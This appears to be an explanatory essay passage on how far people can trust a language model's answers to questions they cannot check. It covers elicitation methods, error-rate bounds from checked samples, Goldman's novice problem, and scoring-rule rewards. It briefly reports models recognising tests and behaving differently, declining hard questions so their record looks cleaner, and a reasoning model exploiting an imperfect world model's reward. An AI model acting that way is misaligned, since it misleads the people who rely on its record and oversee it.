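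*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports much better results with a related method, which searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that a model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. This worked about as well as training on the correct answers for checking solutions to school mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions, and better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging how helpful a reply is. But it failed when the researchers wanted the model to prefer poems that mention the sun, because nothing made that preference stand out from other possible ones. The method finds a concept that comes naturally to the model, and in the tasks where it worked, that concept happened to be close to the truth.

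A needle search has features that make this harder. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested such methods on data where something else was more prominent than truth, where true and false statements were unequal in number, or where some questions had no answer the model could know. No method worked reliably on any of the three kinds of data, and combining methods only partly helped. The physician's list has 999 false candidates for each true one, and it arguably has the other two features as well.

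Developers can also train a model on questions people can check and hope that it stays accurate on harder ones. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which ranked questions by how language models performed on them, found that training on easy questions didn't bring consistent gains across the whole range of difficulty.

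These experiments can only use hard questions whose answers someone knows, because researchers have to score the answers. They show, for example, that accuracy can carry over from school science to university science. An honest reporter and a reporter that predicts experts' beliefs would both pass such a test, since the experts know university science.

### What 300 correct answers prove

Without access to a model's internal state, a user can look at its record. Suppose she has independently checked 300 answers and found no errors. If the model errs on a share ε of such questions, and errors are independent, the chance of a clean record is

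(1 − ε)^300

The probability that 300 checks find no errors falls to 5% when the error rate ε is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. An error rate above 1% would therefore produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% means. More generally, n clean checks put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. A single error in 300 checks would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

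The bound works very well for some tasks. In one of mochenyang's examples, a model has to extract one number from a table in each of a million PDF files. Checking an answer takes as much work as finding it, so nobody will check them all. But if someone checks 300 files chosen at random and every number is right, she can be fairly confident that at most about 10,000 of the million are wrong. That is good enough for many purposes, even though she won't know which ones are wrong.

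It works because the 300 files are a random sample of the files she cares about. A record on checkable questions isn't a random sample of the uncheckable ones, which are often harder. Suppose people can check 80% of a model's answers and draw their 300 from those. All they can conclude about its overall error rate is that it is below

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

because every answer they couldn't check might be wrong.

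The questions may also differ in kind, which can make even the size of the error rate misleading. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and then 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis's figure for the model was 51%. The two evidently measure different things, and Artificial Analysis counts only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The physician could not learn from either figure how often the model is wrong about new drugs.

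A model's record can be misleading if the model declines difficult questions, because the record then covers only the questions it answered. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested, and Davidson and colleagues note that recent leading models have started to recognise tests.

In a search, the model also selects the answer, from candidates that are mostly wrong. Suppose it has judged 300 useless treatments and rejected every one. That record would sound excellent for a colleague, but it is far too short for a checker in a large search. The model's false acceptance rate could still be 1%, the same as that of the physician's laboratory test, so her precision ceiling might again be below 10%. To be confident of a ceiling of at least 50%, she would need the model to reject about 3,000 useless treatments without accepting any. For 90%, she would need about 27,000.

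The most relevant record would be the trial results of the model's earlier picks from similarly long lists for similar diseases. If 300 such picks had all worked, the physician could reasonably accept the next one. But at $50 million per trial, testing them would cost $15 billion, and there may not be 300 sufficiently similar diseases.

### Goldman's novice

People faced this problem long before language models. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree on a subject she can't judge. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how qualified people rate them (including through credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

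Several of these are weaker evidence when the expert is a language model. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers objections more quickly and smoothly than the other. A model's fluency is poor evidence, because training produces it whether or not the answer is right. Goldman also warns that followers who would agree with their leader whatever he said add no evidence beyond the leader's own opinion. Models that learned from the same text aren't quite that dependent on one another, but a panel of nine may provide only about as much information as two independent judges. Bias is also a concern, since developers often train models to win people's approval.

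Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't judge an expert's claims must still find out which of his past claims were right. Goldman answers that a claim she can't judge at one time can be easy to check at another. Only someone who knows astronomy can work out today that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see whether it happens. If an astronomer's earlier predictions came true, a novice has good reason to think that he knows something she doesn't, even if she never learns how he makes them.

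A model could earn trust in the same way by predicting the results of experiments before anyone runs them. The predictions must be ones an ignorant forecaster would probably get wrong, because someone who knows nothing about the physician's 1,000 treatments can be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that each one will fail.

### Rewards settled by events

Reddy M and Karmakar propose training models on such predictions, in a scheme they call proof-carrying cognition. As a model reasons, it states claims and gives each one a probability. A second model, the *world model*, predicts how the claims will turn out, and its predictions determine an immediate reward. When an experiment or event later settles a claim, the result corrects the world model and adjusts the reward.

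The reward uses a *proper scoring rule*, under which a model does best by stating the probability it really believes. A simple one charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim is true with probability q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p = q and larger when the model overstates or understates its confidence. Unlike a reward for human approval, this penalty gives a model no incentive to output what a labeller would believe when the model has better information.

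The experiments behind the proposal are small, and all of them use programs, which a computer can check immediately by running them. In one test, a correction learned from real outcomes reduced the errors in a language-model judge's estimates by 59%, while showing the judge past outcomes in its prompt made the estimates worse. Checking the programs that the current checker rated highest was about ten times as efficient as checking random ones. This suggests that a laboratory should use some of its tests on the candidates a model rates highest, to learn where the model is overconfident.

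Reddy M and Karmakar argue that reality can't be gamed, only predicted. This is true of settled outcomes that the reasoning model can't influence, but most of the reward comes from the world model before the outcome is known. The world model is another imperfect checker, so the reasoning model can learn to exploit its mistakes. The scheme therefore includes an alarm that gives the immediate reward less weight when the world model's predictions drift too far from the outcomes, but the alarm failed its first planned test.

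The scoring rule also helps little in finding rare answers. A model that gives all 1,000 treatments a 0.1% chance has an average penalty of about 0.001, and a model that knows exactly which one works has a penalty of zero. Nearly all of that difference comes from the one treatment that works, so the two models' rewards barely differ until someone tests that treatment.
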